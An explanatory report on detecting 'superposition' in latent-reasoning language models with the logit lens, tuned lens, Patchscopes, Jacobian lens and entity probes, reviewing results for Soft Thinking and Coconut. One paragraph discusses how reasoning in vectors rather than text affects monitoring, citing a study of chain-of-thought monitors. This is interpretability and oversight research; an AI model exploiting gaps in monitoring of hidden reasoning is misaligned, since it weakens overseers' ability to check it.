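# Detecting superposition in language model hidden states with the logit lens and entity-level probes

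## What is superposition in a hidden state, and why look for it?

A language model usually works through a problem by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Since 2024, several research groups have built models that carry out some or all of these steps as vectors (lists of numbers) that go back into the model without being turned into words. One claim that has drawn particular interest is that a single vector can hold several candidate next steps at once, which would let the model pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel, where a written text has to follow one. Researchers call this superposition, by analogy with quantum mechanics.

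Researchers can check the claim with two tools. The logit lens converts an internal vector into probabilities over words, and an entity-level probe adds up these probabilities for each candidate in a problem. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) applied both tools to three kinds of model and found signs of superposition only in small models that they had trained from scratch on the task.

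### Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. QwQ-32B, the main model in the first of the three settings, has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens. For each token k, the model stores a vector e_k, called the token's embedding. These vectors make up the embedding matrix.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, 12 in the small, much-studied GPT-2 and 64 in QwQ-32B. The first layer receives the embeddings of the input text. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text. It first uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. The vector for one position after one layer is called a hidden state. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 5,120 in QwQ-32B.

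To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state h by an output matrix U, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is a score z_k, or logit, for every token k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw, appends its embedding to the input and runs again. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and output, so a token's embedding is also the direction that raises its logit.

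In chain of thought, a model generates reasoning tokens before its answer. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but only one token's embedding becomes the next input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) describe this as a basic limitation in *Soft Thinking*, because when several continuations are plausible, the model has to choose one early and may spend the rest of the chain on the wrong one.

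### Three ways of reasoning without words

A latent thought is a vector that a model feeds back to itself in place of a written reasoning token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared three settings that differ in where this vector comes from and how much training they involve.

Soft Thinking, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs no training at all. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual, but instead of picking a token it takes the average of the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

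soft token = Σ_k p_k e_k

If the model gives 0.6 to one token and 0.4 to another, the next input is 0.6 of the first embedding plus 0.4 of the second. This continues until the end-of-thinking token is the most probable, and then the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues also gave a mathematical motive for the method. The exact probability of an answer is a sum over all chains of reasoning, each weighted by its own probability, and that sum has far too many terms to compute. At each step, they replaced the average over many separate runs with one run on the average input. The two would be equal if the model's output depended linearly on its input, but a transformer is not linear, so the accuracy of the approximation has to be tested empirically.

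Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced the second setting, Coconut (chain of continuous thought), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut feeds the final hidden state at one position directly into the next as its input embedding, without converting it to a token. Pretraining on text does not prepare a model for such inputs, so Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 in stages. The model first learned to write out full chains of reasoning. At stage k, latent thoughts (the hidden states fed back as inputs) replaced the first k written steps, and the model learned to produce the remaining steps and the answer. On the logic puzzles described below, one thought replaced each step, and no written steps were left after six stages. The training loss covers only the remaining text and does not specify what a latent thought should contain. Hao and colleagues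 point out that this objective encourages thoughts that help predict the text that follows, whether or not they resemble the steps they replaced.

The third setting keeps the Coconut loop but starts from random weights. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, trained a two-layer model like this, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues followed them with models of 2 to 12 layers. One might want to read the contrast between fine-tuned and from-scratch models as a clean test of what pretraining does. Other things change along with it, however. The from-scratch models solve a simplified version of the puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, while GPT-2 spells a made-up name such as "lempus" with several tokens. The training stages differ as well: at stage i the from-scratch model learns to predict only the i-th step from i latent thoughts, and so never trains on a whole written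 chain. (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also ran a version with written chains first and latent thoughts afterwards.)

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method. It trains one model both to write out its reasoning and to use latent thoughts instead. When the model uses latent thoughts, training moves its hidden states just before the answer closer to those it has when it writes the reasoning out.

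Humans and automated monitors can inspect written reasoning. Latent thoughts are vectors instead of text, so overseeing models that use them depends on whether other tools can recover what the vectors carry. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) built monitors to detect when a model relies on a hint in the question. They found that success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text or vectors.

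### A puzzle with a fork in it

Hao and colleagues built ProsQA, a set of puzzles that search should help solve. Each puzzle lists statements of the form "every A is a B" about invented categories, introduces some individuals, and asks which of two categories one individual belongs to. The statements form a directed graph, with a node for each individual or category and an arrow for each statement. Solving the puzzle means finding which of the two categories can be reached by following arrows from that individual. On average, a puzzle has 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and the shortest route to the answer takes 3.8 steps.

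Rizvi-Martel and colleagues illustrate the task with a small example. Rex is a dax. Every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple? Rex is a blicket, because every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket. Nothing further follows from Rex being a zug.

A model could get there in at least three ways, and each would leave a different trail in its intermediate steps:

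| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain, right turn | dax | wug | blicket |
| Parallel search | dax | wug and zug | blicket |
| Shortcut | blicket | blicket | blicket |

In the written chain, the model has to name either wug or zug at step 2. If it names zug, it must go back and try again, or it will go wrong. Hao and colleagues describe a GPT-2 model, trained on written chains, that reached a dead end and then wrote a link that was not in the puzzle. In a parallel search, the second vector represents both wug and zug, and the third adds whatever follows from either, so the model never has to choose between them.

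A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without the step-by-step or parallel search that the task was meant to require. In the shortcut shown in the table, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute to fine-tuned Coconut, the model works out the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from one latent thought to the next. The miniature puzzle also allows a simpler shortcut. Gorple occurs in none of the statements, so a model could answer correctly by choosing the word that does. Full-size ProsQA puzzles prevent this because both candidates are nodes in the graph. Hao and colleagues also balanced the groups of nodes that descend from the right and wrong starting points, and shuffled the order of the two options, to keep models from exploiting such regularities.

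A transformer could in principle get the answer in one pass without a shortcut, though, by following the arrows over several rounds of computation as the text passes up through its layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can decide whether one node of an n-node graph leads to another, with no written reasoning, provided that the input includes enough blank padding tokens. For 23 nodes, the formula gives 28 layers. GPT-2 has 12, so the proof does not cover it. But 28 layers are enough for any 23-node graph, and choosing between two candidates, one of which is certain to be right, may well take fewer.

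### What counts as superposition

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say that a model reasons in superposition at some position if its hidden state there "encodes in token space a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". In the Rex puzzle, a latent thought that carries both wug and zug at step 2 would meet this definition. The wording changed between versions of their paper, and the phrase "in token space" matters for what the logit lens can detect.

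They then distinguish two ways superposition might arise. In forced superposition, whoever runs the model builds the input as a weighted average of token embeddings, as Soft Thinking does. The blend is certainly present at the input, but tests are needed to show whether any of it survives in later layers. Learned superposition has to emerge when a model trains with latent thoughts on a task that rewards exploring several paths in parallel. Nobody constructs the blend in this case, so whether one exists at any layer is an open question.

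Read strictly, the definition also covers much ordinary written reasoning, because whenever the next token is uncertain, the model's final hidden state encodes a spread of probability over several candidates. Latent reasoning differs because a latent thought can pass these alternatives on to the next step. In a written chain, choosing one token removes the others from the next input, which Zhu and colleagues compare to the collapse of a quantum state. For the claim to hold, a latent thought must therefore spread probability over both wug and zug, and later steps must use both.

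Superposition has an older meaning in research on the internals of neural networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for networks that represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions. In one example, a tiny network stores five features in two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon, though they interfere somewhat when more than one is active. This feature superposition concerns how many directions a network fits into its space across all possible inputs. The superposition in this report concerns how many candidates one hidden state holds on a single problem, and either kind can occur without the other.

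### The case for expecting it

Hao and colleagues based their original claim on an experiment with fine-tuned GPT-2. They let the model produce one or two latent thoughts, made it switch to text, and recorded how probable each category was as the next word. In one puzzle about Alex, four categories were possible at the first step, and the most probable, lempus, had a probability of only 0.33. After the second thought, the model gave 0.87 to rorpus, which lies on a different branch. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all the nodes one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. The probabilities do resemble such a search, but *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that the experiment does not establish that Coconut needs one to solve ProsQA.

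Zhu and colleagues supplied a theoretical argument. They considered graph reachability, the problem behind ProsQA: given a directed graph, a starting node and two candidates, exactly one of which the starting node leads to, say which one. Write V_c for the set of nodes that lie within c steps of the start, and u_v for the embedding of node v. Their central lemma is that one can choose the weights of a two-layer transformer so that its c-th latent thought is

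t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) · Σ_{v ∈ V_c} u_v

In words, the thought is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes within c steps, scaled to length one.

In the construction, the prompt lists every arrow as a source token, a target token and a marker that ends the entry. The first layer copies the source and target onto the marker, so that one position holds the whole arrow. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the markers whose source it already contains. This works because the embeddings are mutually orthogonal, so the inner product of the thought with a source embedding is positive if that source is in V_c and zero otherwise. Attention then adds the targets of those arrows to the thought. The nodes now have unequal weights, and the thought includes a little noise from other arrows. The feed-forward network removes every component below a threshold and sets the rest to equal size. The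 result is the sum over V_{c+1}, and the same two layers can run again.

In the Rex puzzle, the starting vector is the embedding of Rex. The first thought contains Rex and dax, each with weight 1/√2. The second contains Rex, dax, wug and zug, each with weight 1/2. The third adds blicket, and all five weights become 1/√5, or about 0.45. Earlier nodes stay in the sum, though the table above omits them for simplicity. At the answer token, comparing the two candidates with the last thought gives 0.45 for blicket and 0 for gorple. Each thought after the starting vector is a superposition of several nodes, but the construction involves no feature superposition because every token has its own direction.

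Zhu and colleagues use the lemma to prove that one fixed set of weights solves reachability for every graph up to a given size, as long as the number of latent thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter D, which they describe as the longest path length between two nodes. For written reasoning, the best result they knew of for a constant-depth transformer needs O(n²) steps, where n is the number of nodes. Ignoring constant factors, a graph of 23 nodes would take about 500 written steps, compared with a handful of latent thoughts.

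The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of latent reasoning. The O(n²) figure comes from a known method, and Zhu and colleagues leave for future work a proof that written reasoning needs more steps than latent reasoning. Shorter written chains exist. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), a chain can write out a breadth-first search if its length grows as the number of arrows times the logarithm of the number of nodes, and models trained on chains of that length reached perfect accuracy on random graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. So written text can also keep track of several branches, by listing them one after another.

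Ma and Sojoudi (2026) narrow the gap further in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, where they prove that a two-layer transformer can write out a depth-first search. This search follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last fork and tries the next branch. It enters each node at most once and backs out of it at most once, so it takes fewer than 2n moves on a graph of n nodes, or at most 44 when n is 23. Their transformer must be wider for larger graphs, but so must the one that Zhu and colleagues constructed. The comparison is then between D latent thoughts and at most about 2n written tokens. Latent thoughts save many steps on a broad, shallow graph, but few on a graph that is close to a single line, where D is nearly n.

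The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Zhu and colleagues reported the predicted pattern in small models they trained from scratch. GPT-2, however, starts with weights already trained to predict one token at a time, and the theorem doesn't cover how fine-tuning will change them.

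## How does the logit lens read an intermediate layer?

The logit lens comes from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. GPT-2 turns the hidden state of its last layer into next-token probabilities. nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to the earlier layers of a 48-layer GPT-2 and found that the results often made sense. After text ending in "GPT-3, an", for instance, some earlier layers favoured "enormous" or "massive", although the next word was "autoregressive". From the first layers to the last, the predictions usually went from nonsense to words of the right grammatical type and then to good guesses, and they often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

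### From a hidden state to words

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state h_ℓ at one position after layer ℓ.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix U to get one logit per token.
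4. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.

As a formula:

p^(ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ))

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token probabilities. At an earlier layer, it gives the probabilities the model would produce if the remaining layers changed nothing. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe each layer as adding an update F_ℓ to the hidden state it receives, so that h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ). The last hidden state is then h_ℓ plus the updates of all later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero.

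This additive design, the residual connection, is also the main reason the lens can work. nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its hidden states arbitrarily at each layer and still make the same predictions, but multiplying a middle layer's hidden state by the output matrix would then give gibberish. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave most of the vector unchanged, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Weight decay, a training penalty that grows with the square of each weight, probably helps too, because it favours many small changes over one large one. Roughly, ten changes of size 0.1 add a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while one change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1. Neither argument guarantees that directions keep their meaning across layers.

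The lens has a further justification in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and output. The logit of token k is therefore the inner product of the hidden state with that token's embedding e_k. In Coconut, this means the lens compares a latent thought with the embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues treat the lens on GPT-2 as a measure of cosine similarity between a latent thought and each token. But the inner product also depends on the length of e_k, so a token with a long embedding can outrank one whose direction is closer to that of the latent thought. For Soft Thinking, they justify the lens on the grounds that soft tokens are averages of embeddings. That argument is weaker in a model with separate input and output matrices, because an average of input embeddings need not look like an average after multiplication by the output matrix.

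The hidden state starts as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one, so the logit lens's output shifts from the current token to the next across the layers. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that most of this shift happened in the first layer. Suppose the input at some position is a blend of wug and zug. If the lens decodes a later layer as "blicket", the model may have lost the blend, or it may have used it to predict the next token.

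### Measuring the spread

A toy vocabulary of three tokens, wug, zug and blicket, shows what a blend should look like. Suppose that their embeddings are orthogonal and have length one, and that each logit is 4 times the inner product of the hidden state with the token's embedding. Without normalisation, the lens gives these readings:

| Hidden state | Logits | wug | zug | blicket | Entropy (nats) |
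|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure wug | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 wug + 0.1 zug | 3.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 wug + 0.5 zug | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Pure wug at a quarter of the length | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

The last column is the Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

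Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is 1.10 nats in the toy vocabulary and 11.9 nats in QwQ-32B. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats.

The bottom row of the table shows why normalisation matters. This state points in the same direction as the one in the top row and contains no zug, yet its entropy is higher than that of the equal blend because the vector is short. Scaling every vector to length one removes this effect, giving 0.18 nats for both pure states and 0.80 for the equal blend. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues print the lens formula without a normalisation step. If their code also omits it, some of the difference in entropy between layers may come from differences in vector length. Comparisons within one layer are safer, as long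 as the vectors have similar lengths.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two readings:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is zero when the two readings are identical, and it depends on their order. The divergence of the equal blend from pure wug is 1.28 nats, but the divergence of pure wug from the equal blend is only 0.62. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues put the soft token's reading first and the reading of its most probable token second. They also compute the top-k overlap, the share of the k most probable tokens that two readings have in common, with k = 10. This measure doesn't account for how probable those tokens are, so a reading concentrated on one token can overlap completely with an even split.

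Cosine similarity compares two hidden states directly, without projecting them onto the vocabulary as the logit lens does. It divides their inner product by the product of their lengths, so two vectors pointing the same way score 1 and two orthogonal vectors score 0. In the toy example, pure wug has a cosine of 0.71 with the equal blend but 0.99 with the 90/10 blend. A cosine close to 1 at some layer could therefore mean the model has discarded a blend, or that there was hardly any blend to begin with.

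Evidence of superposition would be readings that are more spread out than those of a model reasoning in written tokens, at the same layer, with the extra probability on candidates that are still possible, such as wug and zug. Entropy measures the spread but doesn't show which tokens receive the probability. An even split between two punctuation marks has the same entropy as one between wug and zug, so researchers also use entity-level probes. The spread would also have to persist across layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take readings at five evenly spaced layers (0, 16, 32, 48 and 63 in QwQ-32B), which shows roughly how deep into the model a blend persists.

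### Meaningless and biased readings

The lens is least reliable in early layers. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that some early-layer readings were good guesses, but just as many were "weird nonsense" such as "Garland". The lens does worse on other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and in BLOOM and OPT 125M the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

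They attribute the logit lens's errors to two causes. The first is that representations change from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, the way the entries of the hidden states vary together grew less similar the further apart two layers were, and in many models the last layer differs sharply from those before it. The output matrix is trained on the format of the last layer, so it can decode an earlier one incorrectly. The second cause is that the logit lens sets the later updates to zero. If those updates are far from zero on average, they act as a constant correction, and removing them gives the output matrix a kind of vector that it never normally receives.

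Readings that look sensible can also be biased. An unbiased lens would give every token the same average probability as the model does. To measure the bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the readings at each layer over a large body of text and compared the result with the average final prediction. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits (about 2.8 to 3.5 nats). For comparison, the divergence between the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times larger than the other, was 0.0068 bits.

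These faults can cause both false positives and false negatives in a test for superposition. A meaningless reading may have high entropy even when the hidden state contains no blend, and a biased reading can hide a real blend by concentrating probability on a few tokens. Comparing two conditions at the same layer cancels some of the bias. It doesn't help if the reading barely responds to the hidden state, because the two conditions will then look alike even when their hidden states differ.

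### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for drift by training a translator for each layer, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The translator's matrix converts the layer's format into that of the last layer, and its vector approximates the average of the updates that later layers would make. Training adjusts only the translator, minimising the KL divergence between its prediction and the model's final prediction on ordinary text. For GPT-2, each layer's translator has about 590,000 parameters, and a full set trains in less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

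The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the models tested. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether it uses the same information as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, erased them one at a time, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with little loss. This suggests that translators might also transfer to fine-tuned Coconut models, but Vicuna still takes ordinary tokens as input, and a translator trained on text might not suit positions that hold latent thoughts.

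The training target is a drawback for detecting superposition, because the translator learns to predict the model's final output rather than what the hidden state holds at an intermediate layer. If later layers usually settle on one candidate, a good translator will learn to predict which one. If the choice is hard to predict, the translator should spread its probability over the candidates, and the spread will partly reflect its uncertainty about later layers. Neither result would show whether the hidden state contained both wug and zug.

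A translator is also only a linear map plus a constant, so *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that it cannot account for content that favours the answer only after a later feed-forward network transforms it. In some studies the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an analysis of 100 yes/no reading questions and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though this was an exploratory check with one random seed.

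### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to decode a hidden state. The method inserts a hidden state from one run into a second run on a different prompt, and the model continues from there. To find out which token the hidden state represents, the second prompt repeats a few arbitrary tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. It ends with a placeholder, whose hidden state is replaced with the one under study. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs the token that the hidden state represents. The logit lens is a special case in which the hidden state goes straight to the last layer, so no further layers process it.

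From layer 10 upwards, this method predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens and a tuned lens in all four models tested, which had 6 to 13 billion parameters. The tuned lens here was a linear regression onto the last hidden state, without the KL training that Belrose and colleagues used. The method can also show how a model's interpretation of a name changes across layers. Moving up the layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", Ghandeharioun and colleagues got descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

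Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct description does not prove that the hidden state contained all of it. Those layers could also remove information from a blend. Given a vector that is half wug and half zug, they might drop zug, and the output would look as if zug had never been there.

### The Jacobian lens

A more recent method starts from what a hidden state does to the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change to a hidden state would alter the last layer, both at the same position and at every later one. For small changes the answer is a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the effect of each number in h_ℓ on each number in the last hidden state. Because the model is nonlinear, this matrix differs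 from one text to another. They average it over positions and over 1,000 short texts to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and then read the hidden state as before:

p^(ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J_ℓ set to the identity matrix. Suppose a middle layer stores wug along a direction a that is orthogonal to the embedding of wug, and later layers usually convert a into that embedding. The logit lens misses wug because the inner product of a and the embedding is zero. The Jacobian lens first multiplies a by J_ℓ, which gives a vector close to the embedding, so wug appears in the reading. J_ℓ is averaged over many texts, so it reflects what a direction generally leads the model to output rather than its role in one particular sentence. The average also includes later positions, so the reading can contain words that the model is not about to produce.

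This makes the Jacobian lens better suited to finding the unspoken intermediate steps that a test for superposition needs to detect. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next word. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four, and the tuned lens came last overall. On a prompt that led through Mars to the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed the last two, but gave only fragments of words until about 60 per cent of the way through the layers. The tuned lens already showed "red" at 38 per cent. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came entirely from the constant b_ℓ,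 which is the same for every input and therefore carries no information about the hidden state.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the hidden states to test whether the directions affect the model's answers. In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5, more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes these models, and were testing their own method. Others have begun to use it on open models. *Silent Dissent* (2026), for example, applies it alongside the logit lens to rank entities in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

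The method has no direction for a multi-token name like "lempus", because each direction stands for a single token. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. An average over many texts can also fit any one of them poorly, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) groups hidden states into eight clusters per layer and computes a separate average for each. Gurnee and colleagues also note that a reading lists concepts without showing how they relate. Finding both wug and zug in the list would not reveal whether the model treats them as alternatives, consecutive steps or two facts about Rex.

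The Jacobian lens and the logit lens give the same reading of Coconut's latent thoughts, because those thoughts come from the last layer, where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The two lenses can differ only in earlier layers or at the next position, where the thought is fed back as input. At that position, the Jacobian lens would show what the thought leads the model to output, but the thought enters at the lowest layers, where the lens is least reliable.

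## What does the logit lens show when a model is fed a blend of tokens?

Soft Thinking is the easiest of the three settings to test, because each input is a blend of known tokens in known proportions. Zhang and colleagues argued that this blend "naturally preserves a 'superposition'" and lets a model explore several reasoning paths in parallel. In their example, 43 × 34, the model spread its probability over several next tokens while working out how to proceed, but put nearly all of it on one token during the arithmetic. At one point it split its probability between multiplying by 4 and multiplying by 30, and a few steps later it multiplied by 4.

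These probabilities show what goes into a soft token, but not whether the model makes use of all of it.

### Comparing soft tokens with ordinary ones

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared soft tokens with ordinary ones in two experiments, using QwQ-32B, Qwen2-1.5B (a small base model with 28 layers) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (a reasoning model with 80 layers). The maths problems came from the school-level GSM8K, MATH500, and the harder AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Each soft token combined the 15 most probable tokens, and they took readings at five layers on every 50th step. They stopped generation at 2,048 tokens, but QwQ-32B's written solutions average 4,326 tokens on MATH500 and 13,445 on AIME 2024, so the readings come mostly from the earlier part of the reasoning.

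In the first comparison, each model solved the same problem twice, once with soft tokens and once with ordinary greedy decoding. The average entropy at each layer was nearly identical in the two runs. It was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the last. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take this as evidence against superposition. But Soft Thinking builds its next input from roughly the same distribution that the logit lens reads at the last layer, so entropy near zero there means the next soft token will be almost a single token.

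Two separate runs can also differ in content, so the second comparison changed one token at a time. At every 50th step of a Soft Thinking run, the researchers processed the sequence twice, once with the soft token and once with it replaced by its most probable token, keeping the soft tokens at all earlier positions. In QwQ-32B on MATH500, the KL divergence between the two logit lens readings was about 10⁻⁴ in the middle layers and at most about 10⁻¹, with the largest values at the first and last layers. In the 70B model on AIME 2024, it stayed near zero from layer 20 onwards. The cosine similarity between the two hidden states averaged 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B.

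The paper is inconsistent about how many problems were used for its main plots. The captions give 500, but an appendix lists five selected problems and describes them as the same for all experiments. Other plots in the appendix average over whole datasets and show similarly small divergences, so the result does not seem to depend on those five.

### How much of a blend was there?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also measured the entropy of the weights in each soft token, which averaged only 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 nats in Qwen2-1.5B. For a blend of two tokens, these values correspond to splits of about 96/4 and 98/2. If the two embeddings are orthogonal and equally long, a 96/4 blend has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its main token at the input, so the high similarities in later layers are not evidence of collapse. The researchers acknowledge that "there is little superposition to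 exploit in the first place".

Averaging over all steps may also hide signs of superposition. In QwQ-32B, the standard deviation of the entropy was 0.34 nats, almost twice the mean, so most soft tokens were probably close to a single token and a minority were real blends. If a quarter of the steps were split evenly between two tokens and the rest were single tokens, the mean would be 0.17 nats and the standard deviation 0.30. Any sign of superposition should appear in that quarter, but an average over all steps mostly reflects the other steps.

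This also makes it hard to say where a collapse happens, if there is one. An earlier version of the paper, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, places it "within the first few layers". But the researchers took no readings between layers 0 and 16 of QwQ-32B, and the divergence was already small at layer 0.

### Testing real forks

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, had studied the same question in QwQ-32B several months earlier. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. At each step they compared the model's next-token predictions when the input was the soft token, its most probable token alone, or the runner-up alone. They measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 for identical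 distributions to a maximum of 0.69 nats.

The predictions after the soft token were usually almost identical to those after the top token, and often as far as possible from those after the runner-up. Wu and colleagues concluded that the top token dominates, but lopsided blends would give this result even without any collapse. If the top token and the runner-up lead to completely different predictions, and the model mixes them faithfully in a ratio of 96 to 4, the result diverges from the top token's prediction by only 0.014 nats and from the runner-up's by 0.61.

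Wu and colleagues' logit lens experiment avoids this problem. They chose forks where the two most likely tokens led to very different predictions, and set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. They then ran the model on the blend and on each token separately. At each layer, they took the top five tokens from each single-token run and measured what share of them appeared in the blend's top ten. Both shares rose during the first two or three layers. After that, the top token's share rose to 100 per cent, while the second token's fell but did not reach zero, which they attribute to tokens that both runs had in common.

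This is better evidence of collapse than the token swap, because the blend was substantial and both tokens were plausible continuations. The runner-up could still have left a weak trace, since a continuation of it that ranked eleventh would be missed, however close it was to the tenth.

Wu and colleagues call the consequence the "Greedy Pitfall". If only the top token affects the next prediction, the model follows the path greedy decoding would take, and its confidence in that path grows. To check this, they took the top token from each step of a Soft Thinking run and compared the resulting text with the greedy text. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The soft runs were much closer to the greedy text than ordinary sampled runs were, but the similarity declined as the texts grew longer, so the minor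 tokens must have had some influence.

Other experiments with blended embeddings had found more gradual behaviour. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), a model treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether the model said this animal meowed depended on the proportions. Blends of logical operators such as "and" and "or" produced operators with truth values between true and false. By contrast, Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, found almost pure answers to questions about the colour of a three-word blend.

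### Equal weights

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues took another approach to the lopsided weights, giving the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens equal weight at every step. These blends have entropies of 1.10, 2.30 and 2.71 nats, many times higher than those of the usual soft tokens. In both QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B, the readings in the middle layers were still close to those for the most probable token alone. With 15 tokens in QwQ-32B, the entropy at each layer was indistinguishable from that of ordinary reasoning.

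The result rules out the explanation that there was nothing to detect, but an equal blend does not show which of its tokens was the most probable. If the reading still matches the one for that token, the model may have used the preceding text to infer which token fits best, or the reading may depend so little on the current token that the runner-up would have given the same result. Directly comparing the readings for the top token and the runner-up would help decide between these explanations. Wu and colleagues found that the overlap falls for the runner-up, which suggests that the readings do differ at forks, at least in later layers.

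Equal weights are also an odd way to represent alternatives. At a typical step, one token has nearly all the probability, so an equal blend of three gives two-thirds of the weight to tokens with very little probability. Such a blend mainly tests how well the model tolerates noise. QwQ-32B tolerated three-token blends fairly well. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 97.08 per cent with ordinary tokens to 93.97 per cent, and its solutions became about 25 per cent longer. So the blends affected the reasoning, even though the middle-layer readings hardly changed.

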